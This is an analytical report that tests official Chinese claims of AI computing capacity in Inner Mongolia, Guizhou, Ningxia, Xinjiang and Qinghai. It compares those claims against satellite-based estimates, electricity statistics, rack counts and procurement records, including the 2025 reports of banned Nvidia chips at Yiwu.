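Images are more decisive when a company claims more computing capacity than its site could support. A hundred thousand B300 chips, with their servers and other equipment, need about 220 MW of IT power. If a company said it was running that many in a building with 20 MW of cooling, an analyst could reject the claim without knowing anything about the chips inside.

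## Checking official capacity claims in Inner Mongolia, Guizhou and Ningxia

Local governments in western China publish a new computing total every few months, usually without stating the numerical precision. An analyst can compare an official total with estimates for individual campuses and with the electricity that the area's data centers use, since satellites cannot measure petaflops. This works best in Inner Mongolia, where two large campuses have satellite-based estimates. Guizhou and Ningxia seem to have no such public estimates, so the checks there rely on documents.

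### Inner Mongolia's 363,000 petaflops

Inner Mongolia had 363,000 petaflops of computing capacity by August 2026, according to Xinhua's *Inside China's "unlikely" AI computing hub* (2026). In July 2025, China Daily (2025) gave the total as 126,000, so the claimed capacity nearly tripled in 13 months. The Next Web's *Inner Mongolia signs $27bn of AI computing projects* reports official August figures of 150,000 petaflops for the 62 computing centers in Horinger New Area and 172,000 for Ulanqab, which leaves about 41,000 for the rest of the region.

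According to Sinocities, the Hohhot area, which includes Horinger, focuses more on state telecom companies and banks, while Ulanqab has attracted more private investment. Alibaba runs nearly half of Ulanqab's data centers, according to an AI-generated summary of Caixin Global's *How a Windswept City in North China Became an AI Powerhouse* (2026).

Epoch AI estimates Huawei's Horinger campus at 160,000 petaflops and VNET's Ulanqab campus at 243,000, both at 8-bit precision. Huawei's current chips run half as fast at 16-bit precision as at 8-bit.

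| Campus estimate and matching official total | Estimate at 8-bit | Estimate at 16-bit | Official total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei campus, Horinger New Area | 160,000 P | 80,000 P | 150,000 P |
| VNET campus, Ulanqab | 243,000 P | 122,000 P | 172,000 P |
| Both campuses, Inner Mongolia | 403,000 P | 202,000 P | 363,000 P |

The two campuses would have more computing capacity than officials report for the entire region if measured at 8-bit precision, and 56 percent of the reported total at 16-bit precision. The simplest explanation is that officials count 16-bit operations, but the comparison also depends on dates, chips and missing sites.

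The comparison at Horinger depends on when officials compiled their total, because Epoch AI counts Building 5, which accounts for nearly half of the campus's power, only from August 18, 2026. If officials compiled the total earlier that summer, the matching estimate is about 81,000 petaflops at 8-bit precision, well within Horinger's official total of 150,000. Timing can't explain the gap in Ulanqab, because the VNET estimate hasn't changed since December 2025, but the choice of chip could. If VNET's tenant used Nvidia's H20, the campus would have only about 65,000 petaflops at 8-bit precision, and the official total could be an 8-bit figure after all.

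Even at 16-bit precision, VNET's 71 percent share of Ulanqab's capacity looks too high for a city where Alibaba runs nearly half of the data centers. Empty racks may partly explain this. *Once known for grasslands and volcanoes* (Zhang, 2026) reports that 460,000 of the 720,000 server racks in Ulanqab's main industrial zone, or 64 percent, are in operation. If VNET's campus were also 64 percent full, it would have about 78,000 petaflops at 16-bit precision, a more believable 45 percent of the city's total.

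Some large sites are also outside the two campuses. The electricity bill for China Mobile's AI data center in Hohhot was about 290 million yuan in 2025, according to a local promotional release cited by The Next Web. At the release's price of 0.36 yuan per kilowatt-hour, that is an average load of about 92 MW. By comparison, Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's whole Horinger campus had 42 MW of IT power at the end of 2025.

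The images support the claim of rapid growth. Between July 2025 and August 2026, the two campuses gained an estimated 162,000 petaflops at 16-bit precision, about two thirds of the increase officials reported for the region.

### Ulanqab's electricity and racks

Electricity use gives a separate check. The local statistics bureau reported that internet data services in Ulanqab used 4 billion kilowatt-hours in the first half of 2026, 85 percent more than a year earlier, according to Caixin Global. Over 181 days, the average load was

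4,000,000 MWh ÷ 4,344 hours ≈ 921 MW

This figure includes cooling and covers ordinary data centers as well as AI.

The number of racks leads to a similar result. Chinese statistics usually count "standard racks" of 2.5 kilowatts each, which may not match the number of physical cabinets. If Ulanqab's figures use this unit, 460,000 operating racks have 1,150 MW of IT power. With 20 percent added for cooling and losses, they would draw 1,380 MW at full load. The measured 921 MW is 67 percent of that, within the usual range of 60 to 80 percent. The match is only approximate because the rack count dates from October, after the period covered by the electricity figure.

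At least one official date is harder to reconcile with the images. Xinhua says the first phase of VNET's planned cluster in Ulanqab has been running since October 2024. The VNET campus that Epoch AI tracks still had no finished roof four months later, and its estimated start of operation is July 2025. Xinhua may be describing an older VNET building elsewhere in the city. If it means this campus, the date is about nine months too early.

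Xinhua's article is still useful because its drone photographs of VNET's operating and unfinished buildings date from September 10, 2026, four months after Epoch AI's latest sharp satellite image of the campus.

### Gigawatts promised to Ulanqab

Press reports put commitments for data centers in Ulanqab at 12.5 GW, about eleven times the estimated power of the racks now operating there. China Daily (2026) cites a Morgan Stanley forecast that China's remote regions would together get 2.4 GW of new orders in 2026 and 3.3 GW in 2027. The two-year total of 5.7 GW is less than half of the commitments reported for Ulanqab alone.

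The city's energy plans also suggest a smaller number. An Ulanqab planning official told Xinhua that about 10 GW of wind and solar power could still be developed around the industrial zone. It would generate more than 30 billion kilowatt-hours a year, which he considered enough to cover future increases in demand. Data centers with 12.5 GW of capacity, running at 70 percent, would use about 77 billion kilowatt-hours a year.

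Zhang reports that companies have signed 109 projects in the zone, worth more than 700 billion yuan (roughly $103 billion). At Epoch AI's standard cost of $38 billion per gigawatt, that would pay for about 2.7 GW with chips installed, far less than 12.5 GW. The 12.5 GW figure could still be a fair total of what companies have said they might build, but much of it probably lacks funding for chips or later phases.

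Officials say nearly 30,000 workers are building 22 projects in the zone. More than thirty data centers are visible on a drive through it, according to The Standard's *Surging AI computing demand reshapes China's data center landscape*. It is hard to tell which of the announced gigawatts those buildings represent.

| Project in Ulanqab | Headline size | Stage supported by the evidence |
|---|---|---|
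| VNET | 700 MW projected for late 2027 | 221 MW estimated to be operating |
| Envision | Over 2 GW | First phase of about 120 MW commissioned |
| GDS | "GW-scale" | Cooperation agreement signed |
| DeepSeek | About 1 GW | Reported by unnamed sources, with no company announcement |

VNET plans 10 GW in three clusters by 2036, and Epoch AI counts the Ulanqab campus as one part of that plan. An analyst who attributed the full 10 GW to Ulanqab would be counting capacity that VNET may build elsewhere.

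Envision (2026) announced on August 6 that it had commissioned a campus "designed to scale to over 2GW". The release gives a million petaflops and up to a million accelerators as figures for the full build-out. But a day later, Lu (2026) wrote in *Envision Turns Wind Power Into AI Power in Northern China* that the site "can provide" a million petaflops. That would be almost three times the capacity that officials claimed for all of Inner Mongolia in the same month.

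The 120 MW first phase is for two Chinese technology companies, according to Enerdata. Two gigawatts for a million accelerators is 2 kilowatts each, so 120 MW would support about 60,000, or 6 percent of that total. Envision hasn't named the chips. A million petaflops from a million chips is one petaflop per chip, close to what Epoch AI's projection for Horinger implies for Huawei's Ascend 950 at 8-bit precision. The Ascend 950 is therefore a reasonable guess for the later phases, but the match is weak evidence of what the first tenants have installed.

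The 2 GW figure is ambiguous. Envision uses it for the size of the campus, while Lu uses it for the renewable generating capacity supplying the campus. Wind and solar plants average much less than their rated capacity. By the planning official's figures, 10 GW in Ulanqab would average about 3.4 GW, so 2 GW would average about 0.7 GW.

Bloomberg reported in July 2026, citing people familiar with the project, that DeepSeek planned a 1 GW data center in Ulanqab that would be partly operating by the end of 2027 or early 2028 (relayed in Oladimeji, 2026, *DeepSeek Plans 1GW Data Center in Inner Mongolia, China*). About a week later, sources told China Daily that DeepSeek and the city were in talks but had not committed to such a site (*Ulaanqab seen as hub for mega AI data centers*, 2026). DeepSeek was leasing limited equipment from local providers.

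By September, DeepSeek was among the companies "erecting giant data centres" in northern China, according to *China is building an AI future far from its biggest cities* (2026), a Bloomberg article published in The Star. DeepSeek still had not confirmed the plan when The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre* reported its planned purchase of Ascend chips, so the project doesn't yet count even as announced. Caixin Global's summary lists DeepSeek among companies that have built computing infrastructure in Ulanqab, but this may refer to the leased equipment.

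VNET's faster buildings took about a year from clearing to estimated operation, so satellite images should show a cleared plot by around the end of 2026 for a data center due to open in late 2027. If they don't, the project could still open on time, since Caixin Global reports that a modular AI data center in Ulanqab can be delivered in 100 days. China now requires national approval before construction of large projects can begin, according to BloombergNEF research cited by The Star. An approval notice naming the owner and address would be better evidence than another anonymous report.

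### Guizhou and the Gui'an campuses

Guizhou's computing capacity passed 150 exaflops in 2025, nearly three times its 2024 figure, according to China Daily. The province had 50 data centers built or under construction and aimed for 190 exaflops in 2026. Nearly all of this capacity appears to be in Gui'an New Area. *Data centers anchor Gui'an's growth surge* (Yang and Liu, 2026) gave more than 160 exaflops for Gui'an alone in March, and a provincial government website gave 170.15 exaflops in July.

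The July article, *Gui'an New Area builds China's premier data and computing hub* (2026), also reports that Gui'an has "attracted" 27 very large data centers but that only 15 are operating, a distinction the March article left out. Besides Huawei, Tencent and Apple, the owners include the three big telecom companies and, according to China Daily, the games company NetEase.

Dated pictures of these campuses are scarce. AFP published a photograph of Huawei's largest data center taken on July 24, 2026. Its reporters heard a hum there, which shows that some equipment was running, but not how much.

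Documents allow a partial check. Yang and Liu report that Huawei Cloud has installed 105 "super-nodes" in Gui'an. If these are Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, each has 384 Ascend 910C chips and delivers 300 petaflops at 16-bit precision, according to SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*:

105 × 300 = 31,500 petaflops

That is about a fifth of the 160 exaflops claimed in March if officials count 16-bit operations, or two fifths if they count 8-bit ones. Other Huawei servers and the other companies would have to supply the rest.

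Chip supply also limits which capacity claims are plausible. If Gui'an's AI capacity in July was measured at 16-bit precision and came entirely from 910Cs, it would require about 213,000 of them, nearly a quarter of all those Huawei had reportedly sold by the end of March. The VNET and Horinger estimates already account for almost 30 percent, so the three places together would have more than half. More likely, Gui'an has a mixture of chips, the official figure is at 8-bit precision, or the VNET estimate is too high.

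Investment figures weakly suggest that Guizhou reports its capacity at 8-bit precision. The province reported about $3.14 billion of fixed-asset investment in computing facilities in 2025, while its capacity grew by roughly 100 exaflops. At Epoch AI's estimated cost for VNET, that much capacity would require about $3.5 billion at 8-bit precision or $6.9 billion at 16-bit. But the official investment figure may leave out servers that tenants bought, or include buildings that will open later. Since the best guess for Inner Mongolia is 16-bit, the two provinces may not be counting the same thing, and it isn't safe to add their totals.

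The most useful next step would be to count the cooling equipment across Gui'an. Running 213,000 910Cs should require enough cooling for roughly 290 to 335 MW of IT power. If the equipment could support only 100 MW, that would rule out the combination of 910Cs and 16-bit precision.

A new substation is not enough to answer the same question. A 500-kilovolt substation in Gui'an, where construction began in 2025, will add 4 GW for Huawei, Tencent and other users, according to Data Centre Magazine's *Will Guizhou Emerge as China's AI Data Centre Powerhouse?*. That is more than ten times what the 910C calculation requires, so most of it must be for future growth or other customers. Guizhou has one of the heaviest provincial debt burdens in China, according to researchers cited by AFP. Some of the 12 data centers that aren't operating could therefore take a long time to open.

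### Ningxia and the Zhongwei cluster

The best official figure for Zhongwei is the electricity load of its cloud computing industry, which doubled in a year to 313.5 MW, according to China Daily's *Zhongwei's computing power industry enters new stage* (2026). pv magazine's *China Datang brings online 500 MW solar farm* (2026) gives the projected consumption of the Zhongwei Cloud Base, the main data center park, as 2.29 billion kilowatt-hours a year, or 261 MW on average. The two figures are consistent if 313.5 MW is a peak.

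Sinocities described Zhongwei as one of the smaller and slower clusters, with most of its announced sites belonging to state telecom companies. By January 2025, Global Times counted 16 large data centers there and named Amazon and Meili Cloud as well as the telecom operators. China Unicom had finished three buildings with 8,800 standard racks and more than 14,000 AI chips. The racks amount to only 22 MW, so counting buildings would be a poor way to estimate the site's power.

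In May 2026, the Chinese news site Huanqiu reported that the Cloud Base would become China's first cluster of 100,000 AI chips by June. It described more than ten thousand servers with eight chips each, or at least 80,000 chips. If each chip needs about as much power as a 910C, 100,000 would take roughly 165 to 190 MW including cooling, so the claim is physically possible on a load of 313.5 MW. But the park houses 15 companies, and it's unclear from the report whether the chips work together on one network or are just in the same park.

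Zhongwei's power supply is unusually easy to track by satellite. In May 2026, the state power company Datang opened a 500 MW solar plant that supplies the Cloud Base through four dedicated 110-kilovolt lines and covers about half of its electricity needs. Datang expected a 1.5 GW wind farm to be fully connected by September, and satellite images can show whether its turbines and access roads are in place. Centrin Data has a similar line in Ulanqab, which should deliver 848 million kilowatt-hours a year to its data center, or about 97 MW on average. When a line serves only data centers, analysts don't have to divide a substation's power among unknown customers, but the generating capacity connected to the line still doesn't measure the data centers' load.

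The largest proposal in Zhongwei is less advanced. Yicai's *China's Jinko Power Surges After Revealing USD3.6 Billion Green Computing Center Plan* (2026) reported that the solar developer Jinko Power signed an "investment intention agreement" with the city in April 2026 for a data center with 1 GW of IT power. It would be the company's first data center and would have more than three times the power the city's whole cloud industry was using. Jinko Power's shares rose about 40 percent in a week, so a company can gain a lot from an announcement alone.

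Jinko Power's plan costs $3.6 billion per gigawatt, about a tenth of Epoch AI's figure for a fully equipped AI data center. The company intends to lease out cabinets, so the price presumably covers the buildings, power and cooling, and tenants supply the chips. The 50,000 cabinets would average 20 kilowatts each, twice the power of an ordinary rack but far less than the latest Nvidia racks. GDS's agreement in Ulanqab looks similar, as BTW Media reports over 30 billion yuan for gigawatt-scale clusters.

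A project in Qingyang, in neighboring Gansu, has a very different price. *Gansu to speed up data cluster projects* (Hu and Ma, 2026) describes a planned cluster of 100,000 Chinese chips costing $5.3 billion, or $53,000 per chip. Epoch AI's estimate for VNET works out to about $52,000 per chip, so the Qingyang price almost certainly includes the hardware. Dividing a project's cost by its power or number of chips is a quick way to tell whether an announcement is for a computing cluster or an empty building. Qingyang's official computing capacity was more than 100,000 petaflops at the end of 2025.

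### Empty racks and idle chips

In 2025, the common complaint about Chinese AI data centers was that they were going unused. Introl's *China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer*, a vendor's blog post, reports more than 500 projects announced and more than 150 completed nationally, with up to 80 percent of capacity unused in some facilities. "Unused" can mean that a rack has no servers or that its chips have no work to do. Cheaper rent can fill an empty rack, but old or badly networked chips may stay idle even when other data centers are short of capacity.

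Demand was much stronger by 2026. Electricity use rose 85 percent in Ulanqab and the load doubled in Zhongwei, which would be hard to explain if the new halls were mostly empty. Orders also grew larger. BTW Media reports that the average AI order in China exceeds 50 MW, with contracts of 8 to 15 years, so customers probably expect to use the space.

The 260,000 racks in Ulanqab that were built but not operating amount to 650 MW, almost three times the estimated power of VNET's campus. Lian (2026) wrote in June that Hohhot still needed breakthroughs in how much of its computing capacity is used, and gave a target of more than 400,000 petaflops by the end of the year, up from about 125,000. Huawei's next building at Horinger would add only about 23,000 petaflops at 16-bit precision, so other sites would have to supply nearly all of the increase.

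A satellite image can't show how full a data hall is, because a hall with a third of its racks empty can have the same roof and cooling equipment as a full one. Official petaflop figures don't show how much the computers are used either, because they measure only what the chips could do. Ulanqab's electricity figures are a better guide to use. If the number of operating racks keeps rising while the electricity used per rack falls, the city is probably adding computers faster than demand for them is growing.

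## Checking the 2025 reports of Nvidia-equipped sites in Xinjiang and Qinghai

In July 2025, Bloomberg reported that Chinese companies planned to install more than 115,000 banned Nvidia chips at desert sites in Xinjiang and Qinghai. By late November 2026, the largest of those sites, in Yiwu County in eastern Xinjiang, was running between 13 and 27 percent of the computing capacity in the plan, depending on the numerical precision used for the local figure. Local media describe some of its chips as Chinese-made and don't identify the rest.

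### What Bloomberg found

Bloomberg's *China wants to use 115,000 banned Nvidia chips* draws on an analysis of investment approvals, tender documents and company filings, and on a visit to Yiwu. Local governments in Xinjiang and Qinghai had approved 39 data center projects in the last quarter of 2024. The companies behind the projects wanted Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips, which nobody could legally sell to them without a US license.

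| Finding | Basis |
|---|---|
| 39 approved projects, more than 115,000 H100s and H200s | Approvals, tenders, company filings |
| About 70 percent of the computing capacity in one Yiwu compound | The same documents |
| At least seven projects under construction or with computing-service tenders won by June 2025 | Bloomberg's review of the projects |
| Building work in Yiwu | Site visit |
| Interest from DeepSeek and other startups | An employee of a large investor in Yiwu |
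| About 25,000 banned Nvidia chips in all of China | Two former senior Biden officials |
| Chips bought or delivered | No evidence found |

Asia Business Daily, RCR Wireless and Tom's Hardware don't mention satellite images in their accounts of the investigation. Eight data center operators in Yiwu ignored or rejected the reporters' interview requests, or agreed and then canceled.

Bloomberg wrote that it had "not found evidence that China has amassed, or can amass" the chips. The headline of Asia Business Daily's *China Secures 115,000 Nvidia AI Chips to Build Data Centers* contradicts this, although the article repeats Bloomberg's caveat. RCR Wireless' *China aims to deploy 115,000 Nvidia AI GPUs* doesn't identify which compound Bloomberg meant and points to a computing center planned in Urumqi, more than 500 kilometers from Yiwu. Yiwu County shares its English spelling with a famous trading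 city in eastern China, so searching for 伊吾 is safer.

Bloomberg spoke to more than ten people, including US investigators and people in China's black market. None of those familiar with the US investigations had heard of the Xinjiang buildout. They believed that banned chips were in China, but knew of no network able to obtain more than 100,000 of them and send them to one place. If the estimate of 25,000 banned Nvidia chips in the country was right, all of them together would have filled less than a third of the Yiwu compound.

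The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security didn't answer questions about the project. Its head, Jeffrey Kessler, had recently told lawmakers that chip smuggling was happening, while Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had said in May that there was no evidence of it. Nvidia told Bloomberg that building data centers with smuggled older chips made no business or engineering sense, and that it doesn't support or repair restricted products. Nvidia has an obvious interest in saying so, but its point about support is fair, because builders of large clusters usually rely on Nvidia's specialists, according to Tom's Hardware's *China plans 39 AI data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs*.

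Documented purchases are much smaller. NDTV's *Explained* (2025), a syndicated Reuters report based on more than 100 tenders and academic papers, describes university and military orders for eight H200s at a time and a county-owned company seeking 384. C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) found that Chinese universities and research institutions bought at least 56 restricted American chips between July 2025 and mid-January 2026. These searches would miss private deals, so they can't rule out a large purchase.

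### What 80,500 chips would look like from above

Tom's Hardware calculated the figure of 80,500 chips for Yiwu as 70 percent of 115,000. It also counts the compound as one data center and places the other 38 projects elsewhere. But Bloomberg approached eight operators in Yiwu, so several of the 39 projects may share the compound.

An H100 needs about 1.45 kilowatts with its share of the server and other equipment in the hall:

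80,500 × 1.45 kW ≈ 117 MW of IT power

The facility would need about 160 MW at a peak PUE of 1.4. Its planned computing capacity is almost the same as Epoch AI's current estimate for Huawei's Horinger campus, which uses more power.

The cooling plant would have to remove roughly 129 MW of heat. That would take about 71 air-cooled chillers the size of those at Colossus 2, enough for several long rows, or nine fans if the site used cooling towers as large as Google's in Omaha. Yiwu's average temperature is about 4 degrees Celsius, so its operators may instead use dry coolers, which have coils and fans but no compressor. The number of units could then differ.

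The site would also need two 180 MVA transformers at 220 kilovolts, or four 63 MVA transformers at 110 kilovolts, to keep running if one transformer failed. *三张“金名片” 渝疆协作“新支点”①* (2026), an article on Chongqing's official news site, Hualong (华龙网), reports that a 220-kilovolt substation serves the park. A shift supervisor there said it and a 35-kilovolt substation back each other up. A 35-kilovolt substation usually supplies a few tens of megawatts at most, so if this one can carry the park alone, the present load must be far below 160 MW.

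The building itself is less informative about how many servers the site holds. The main building covers 35,000 square meters. The plan for Yiwu comes to about 10,000 eight-chip servers, which at four to a rack would need around 2,500 racks and perhaps 7,500 square meters, including aisles. The building could therefore hold the whole plan, or a much smaller installation with a lot of empty floor.

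### Yiwu's capacity in 2026

Local officials give Yiwu's capacity in petaflops, so its share of the plan depends on the numerical precision assumed. The 80,500 chips would provide about 159,000 petaflops at 8-bit precision or 80,000 at 16-bit.

| Date | Claim for Yiwu | Share of plan if 8-bit | Share of plan if 16-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of January 2026 | 7,500 P in use | 5% | 9% |
| April 2026 | 21,000 P in operation | 13% | 26% |
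| November 2026 | 21,500 P in operation | 13% | 27% |
| Full build-out | 60,000 P | 38% | 75% |

The January figure comes from Yu Jiangyan (于江艳) of Xinjiang Daily, who also reported that operators were connecting another 14,500 P. The April figure, from Guangming Daily, is close to the January figure plus that 14,500 P. Capacity therefore nearly tripled in under three months, apparently without a new building. Operators were equipping existing halls, so satellite images of the roof might have shown no change.

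Growth then almost stopped. In July, *戈壁荒滩上的“AI粮仓”* (2026), an article in China Development and Reform (中国发展改革), forecast that more than 40,000 P would be running by the end of the year. Hualong's figure on November 30 was 21,500 P.

Part of the delay may be a shortage of staff. In May, a local digital development official told Xinhua that machines were "waiting for" people, because equipment had arrived before staff with the right expertise (*Riding AI boom, NW China emerges as key computing hub*, 2026). The same official said three clients were competing for one company's computing power. Xinhua's reporters saw hundreds of servers running in a 200-square-meter room. This confirms that some computing was under way in Hami, the city that administers Yiwu, but a room of that size is a tiny part of the building.

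An older claim doesn't fit this sequence. Tom's Hardware reports that Bloomberg, in July 2025, cited official statements that Xinjiang had already built a data center with 24,000 P, equivalent to about 12,000 H100s. If that was the Yiwu center, the figure must have included planned or unconnected equipment, since Yiwu had only 7,500 P in use six months later.

### Two precisions in one article

China Development and Reform gives two electricity figures that help explain why Yiwu's petaflops are hard to interpret. It says 10,000 P would use about 35 million kilowatt-hours a year at full load, an average of 4 MW. It also says a one-gigawatt base would support 570,000 to 680,000 P, or 15 to 18 MW per 10,000 P.

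Both figures fit the H100, at different precisions. A gigawatt of IT power would run about 688,000 H100s, which provide 681,000 P at 16-bit precision. If the gigawatt also covers cooling, at the PUE of 1.18 that the article gives for Yiwu, the total is 577,000 P. These totals nearly match the two ends of the published range. The 4 MW figure fits H100s at 8-bit precision with the doubled "sparsity" speeds from data sheets, which together give each chip four times its 16-bit performance.

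The mix-up affects the article's estimate that a gigawatt base in Hami would save 960 million to 1.14 billion yuan a year compared with eastern China. At the article's own electricity prices, 0.30 yuan per kilowatt-hour in Hami and 0.78 in the east, a base drawing a gigawatt all year would save 4.2 billion yuan.

Other chips and overheads could produce similar numbers, so the match with the H100 doesn't prove that anyone used its specifications for the calculation. Even if someone did, that wouldn't show that H100s were installed. The match also doesn't establish which precision the 21,500 P figure assumes, so both ends of the 13 to 27 percent range remain possible.

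### Electricity and money

County statistics avoid the problem of precision. According to the Yiwu County government's *伊吾县2025年国民经济和社会发展统计公报* (2026), the county used 4.87 billion kilowatt-hours in 2025, 16.4 percent more than in 2024. The increase equals an average load of 78 MW. A data center running all 80,500 chips at the usual 60 to 80 percent of capacity would have drawn roughly 100 to 130 MW.

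The full complex therefore can't have been running throughout 2025, unless the county's mines and chemical plants cut their own use. A late start is still possible, because a site that opened in December would barely affect an annual average.

General commercial users, a category that may include the data centers, averaged 21 MW. If the data centers are in that category, their average load for the year could not have exceeded 21 MW. That limit is consistent with January's 7,500 P, which would need 11 to 13 MW on H100s at 16-bit precision. But Chinese utilities bill some data centers as industrial customers, in which case their load would be part of the 526 MW that Yiwu's industry averaged. The 2026 statistics, due around April 2027, will be a better test because most of the present capacity started in early 2026.

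Investment in the county was also too low to cover 80,500 restricted chips. Six electronics and information technology projects brought in 1.17 billion yuan in 2025. The universities in C4ADS's sample paid about 213,000 yuan per chip, so 80,500 would cost 17 billion yuan. The year's investment would have bought about 5,500, with nothing left for buildings. This evidence is weaker than the electricity figures because tenants may have paid for servers that the county doesn't count.

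The investor whose employee spoke to Bloomberg planned to put about 5 billion yuan into the project over 2025 and 2026. Even that would have bought fewer than 25,000 chips.

### No dated satellite image of the Yiwu park

No dated satellite image of the Yiwu park seems to have been published. China Development and Reform's overview of the park is an artist's rendering, and its photographs of the finished building have no dates.

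Captions need checking too. Hualong labels a night photograph of a brightly lit building as the China Mobile–Alibaba Cloud computing center, but the same article reports that the center's contract had only just been awarded. The picture probably shows the older main building, which may house the project's first servers.

An analyst could fill the gap with free satellite images. The park covers 1,400 mu, or 93 hectares, which is about 9,300 Sentinel-2 pixels. It has three roads in each direction, and this grid should stand out against the gravel. Tom's Hardware mentions a large solar power tower in Yiwu, and the ring of mirrors around such a tower is easy to find in these images. The main building opened in November 2024, well before Bloomberg's report appeared, so an image from that autumn should show a finished roof.

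One archive image at 30-centimeter resolution would cost about $500 at the planning price used earlier. The analyst could then compare the cooling equipment in the image with these predictions, which assume chillers of 1.65 MW each.

| What the cooling has to support | IT power | Chillers |
|---|---|---|
| 21,500 P at 8-bit, H100s | 16 MW | 10 |
| 21,500 P at 16-bit, H100s | 32 MW | 19 |
| 21,500 P at 16-bit, Huawei 910Cs | 45 MW | 27 |
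| The full plan, 80,500 H100s | 117 MW | 71 |

Finding 20 chillers and no other cooling would rule out the full plan, but 70 chillers would show only that the owner had prepared for it. The building's design capacity is almost three times the capacity in use.

### Chongqing's computers in Yiwu

The best-documented customers for Yiwu's computing are in Chongqing, a city in southwestern China. Chongqing officials proposed the link during a visit to Yiwu in June 2024, according to Hualong, and the National Data Administration made it an official task two months later. In April 2025 the governments of Chongqing and Xinjiang signed an agreement with China Mobile and Alibaba Cloud. China Mobile builds the computing center and Alibaba supplies Chinese-made servers.

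The first 128 servers, with 2,048 chips, started up in June 2025, a month before Bloomberg's report. Changan, a state-owned carmaker, used them to develop driver assistance. A Changan executive said at a ceremony on September 9, 2026 that using Xinjiang's computers could shorten development cycles by 30 percent, according to *What is a petaflop worth?* (2026), a Beijing Review article. Electricity costs about 0.35 yuan per kilowatt-hour in Yiwu, at most half the price in Chongqing.

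Chongqing Daily reports more than a hundred users, including the carmaker Seres and a consumer finance company. Driver assistance needs large amounts of computing, but none of the named customers is a leading developer of language models. DeepSeek's reported interest in 2025 hasn't led to any announced contract in Yiwu.

The distance is manageable for this work. Hualong reports a one-way delay of 16.2 milliseconds over a 3,100-kilometer route, which is plausible because light in optical fiber would take at least 15.5 milliseconds. In May, Xinhua reported a delay of about 50 milliseconds, perhaps for a round trip over an ordinary connection.

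Claims about how much computing Chongqing gets are harder to reconcile. Chongqing Daily says the Xinjiang-to-Chongqing project passed 10,000 P in December 2025, when the whole Yiwu park had at most 7,500 P in use. Beijing Review cites a September 2026 report from Chongqing's communications regulator that universities and companies in Chongqing were using 340 P in one Xinjiang cluster. The 10,000 P figure may include equipment that was installed or reserved but not yet working.

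China Mobile and Alibaba Cloud are now adding their own center in Yiwu. According to Hualong's September commentary, the first phase is due in 2027 and will provide 10,000 petaflops for about 1.2 billion yuan. That is about half of Epoch AI's estimated cost per petaflop for VNET's Ulanqab campus at 8-bit precision, and a quarter at 16-bit. The budget may leave out some of the servers.

The project has three reported start dates. China Development and Reform reports a foundation-laying in December 2025. Officials held a ceremony in September 2026 to mark the start of construction, but Hualong says real construction began only after the contract was awarded in October. Sentinel-2 images could show which date matches the clearing of the site. Foundations may not appear until spring.

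### Tuoli, Karamay and the regional total

Yiwu is one of several computing parks in Xinjiang, and their claimed capacities add up to more than the total reported for the region. Xinjiang had close to 30,000 P of AI computing at the end of June 2026, according to *数字丝路 乘“数”而上* (2026), a newspaper article on the National Bureau of Statistics' website. Yiwu claimed about 21,000 P by then, and Yu reports that Karamay, an oil city in the north, had passed 20,000 P by the end of 2025, which brings the total for these two sites to about 41,000 P.

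An official in Tuoli, a county near the border with Kazakhstan, told Yu in February 2026 that the county's park had 22 companies and 12,500 P running. Companies had filed plans for 75,000 P, six times as much, and the official expected 30,000 P by the end of the year. Bloomberg's investigation also relied on filings, so the gap at Tuoli is a reason for caution in treating them as forecasts.

Double counting is one likely reason for the mismatch. A company in Urumqi told Xinjiang Daily in June that it had 1,021 P in its own park but more than 5,000 P including outside capacity connected to its platform. If the outside owners also report that capacity, it is counted twice. A scheduling platform in Chongqing connects 25 data centers in ten provinces, with an advertised total of more than 30,000 P, and local governments presumably count some of that capacity as well. Differences in numerical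 precision could also explain part of the gap, and so could ordinary servers, if Karamay's total includes them, because the regional figure covers only AI computing.

Karamay has had a cloud computing park since 2012, so its growth may involve new chips in old buildings. *China Taps Northwestern Energy Hub to Power AI Demand in Shanghai* (Yang, 2026) reports that Karamay supplies computing to Shanghai and shows a liquid-cooled data center in Karamay. One operator there claims an annual PUE of 1.1 and a fifth of the energy use of a traditional data center. For the same servers, the traditional data center would need a PUE of 5.5, far worse than any normal site. The one-fifth figure makes more sense if it refers to cooling energy alone.

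Changji, next to Urumqi, is easier to check. China Unicom started a 16,000 P project there in late May 2026, together with a solar plant that will supply it directly, and the project's manager expected it to open in November. The solar panels and the new hall should be visible in free images. If neither appears in images from the end of autumn, the schedule slipped. Xinjiang as a whole aimed for 60,000 P by the end of 2026, double the June figure. That target is easily confused with the 60,000 P planned for Yiwu alone.

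### Qinghai's smaller sites

Satellite images can test very little of the plan in Qinghai. About 34,500 of the chips Bloomberg counted were for sites outside the Yiwu compound, spread over as many as 38 projects in the two provinces. Each project would average around a thousand chips, or 1.5 MW. A site of that size could fit in one room of an existing telecom building and be cooled by a single large chiller.

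The largest known exception is Turing Town, a project involving the Chinese server maker H3C. Huanqiu calls it the largest green computing project by investment that Qinghai has attracted and says it should reach 20,000 P in 2026. That would take between 15 and 42 MW of IT power, depending on the chip and the numerical precision, so its cooling plant should be visible in a sharp image. H3C sells some servers with Nvidia chips and others with Chinese chips, so its involvement doesn't show which kind the site uses.

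The best places to search in Qinghai are Xining, the provincial capital; neighboring Haidong; and Hainan prefecture, which has some of China's largest solar farms. English searches for "Hainan" mostly return results about the island province, so the Chinese name 海南州 works better. The three state telecom companies' existing data centers complicate the search because they already had cooling and generators before the 2024 approvals. There seems to be no public satellite-based estimate for an AI data center in any of the three areas, and an analyst would learn more from tenders than from another satellite image.

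### Nvidia or Huawei

Analysts can't tell Nvidia chips from Huawei's in a satellite image because both sit indoors in similar racks and give off similar amounts of heat. A cooling plant sized for 80,500 H100s could also serve about 75,000 to 85,000 of Huawei's 910Cs, a difference well within the cooling model's error. Dividing the claimed petaflops by the estimated power doesn't help either, because the uncertainty about which numerical precision the claim uses is larger than the difference between the chips.

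Procurement documents can identify a mix of chips that no image could reveal. In its review, Reuters found a June 2025 tender by a company called Urumqi Jiangsuan for a 20,000 P hub with more than 8,000 H200s, 12,000 Nvidia gaming chips and 4,500 servers containing Huawei's 910C. The 20,000 P total still needs checking, because 4,500 servers with eight 910Cs each would alone provide about 27,000 P at 16-bit precision.

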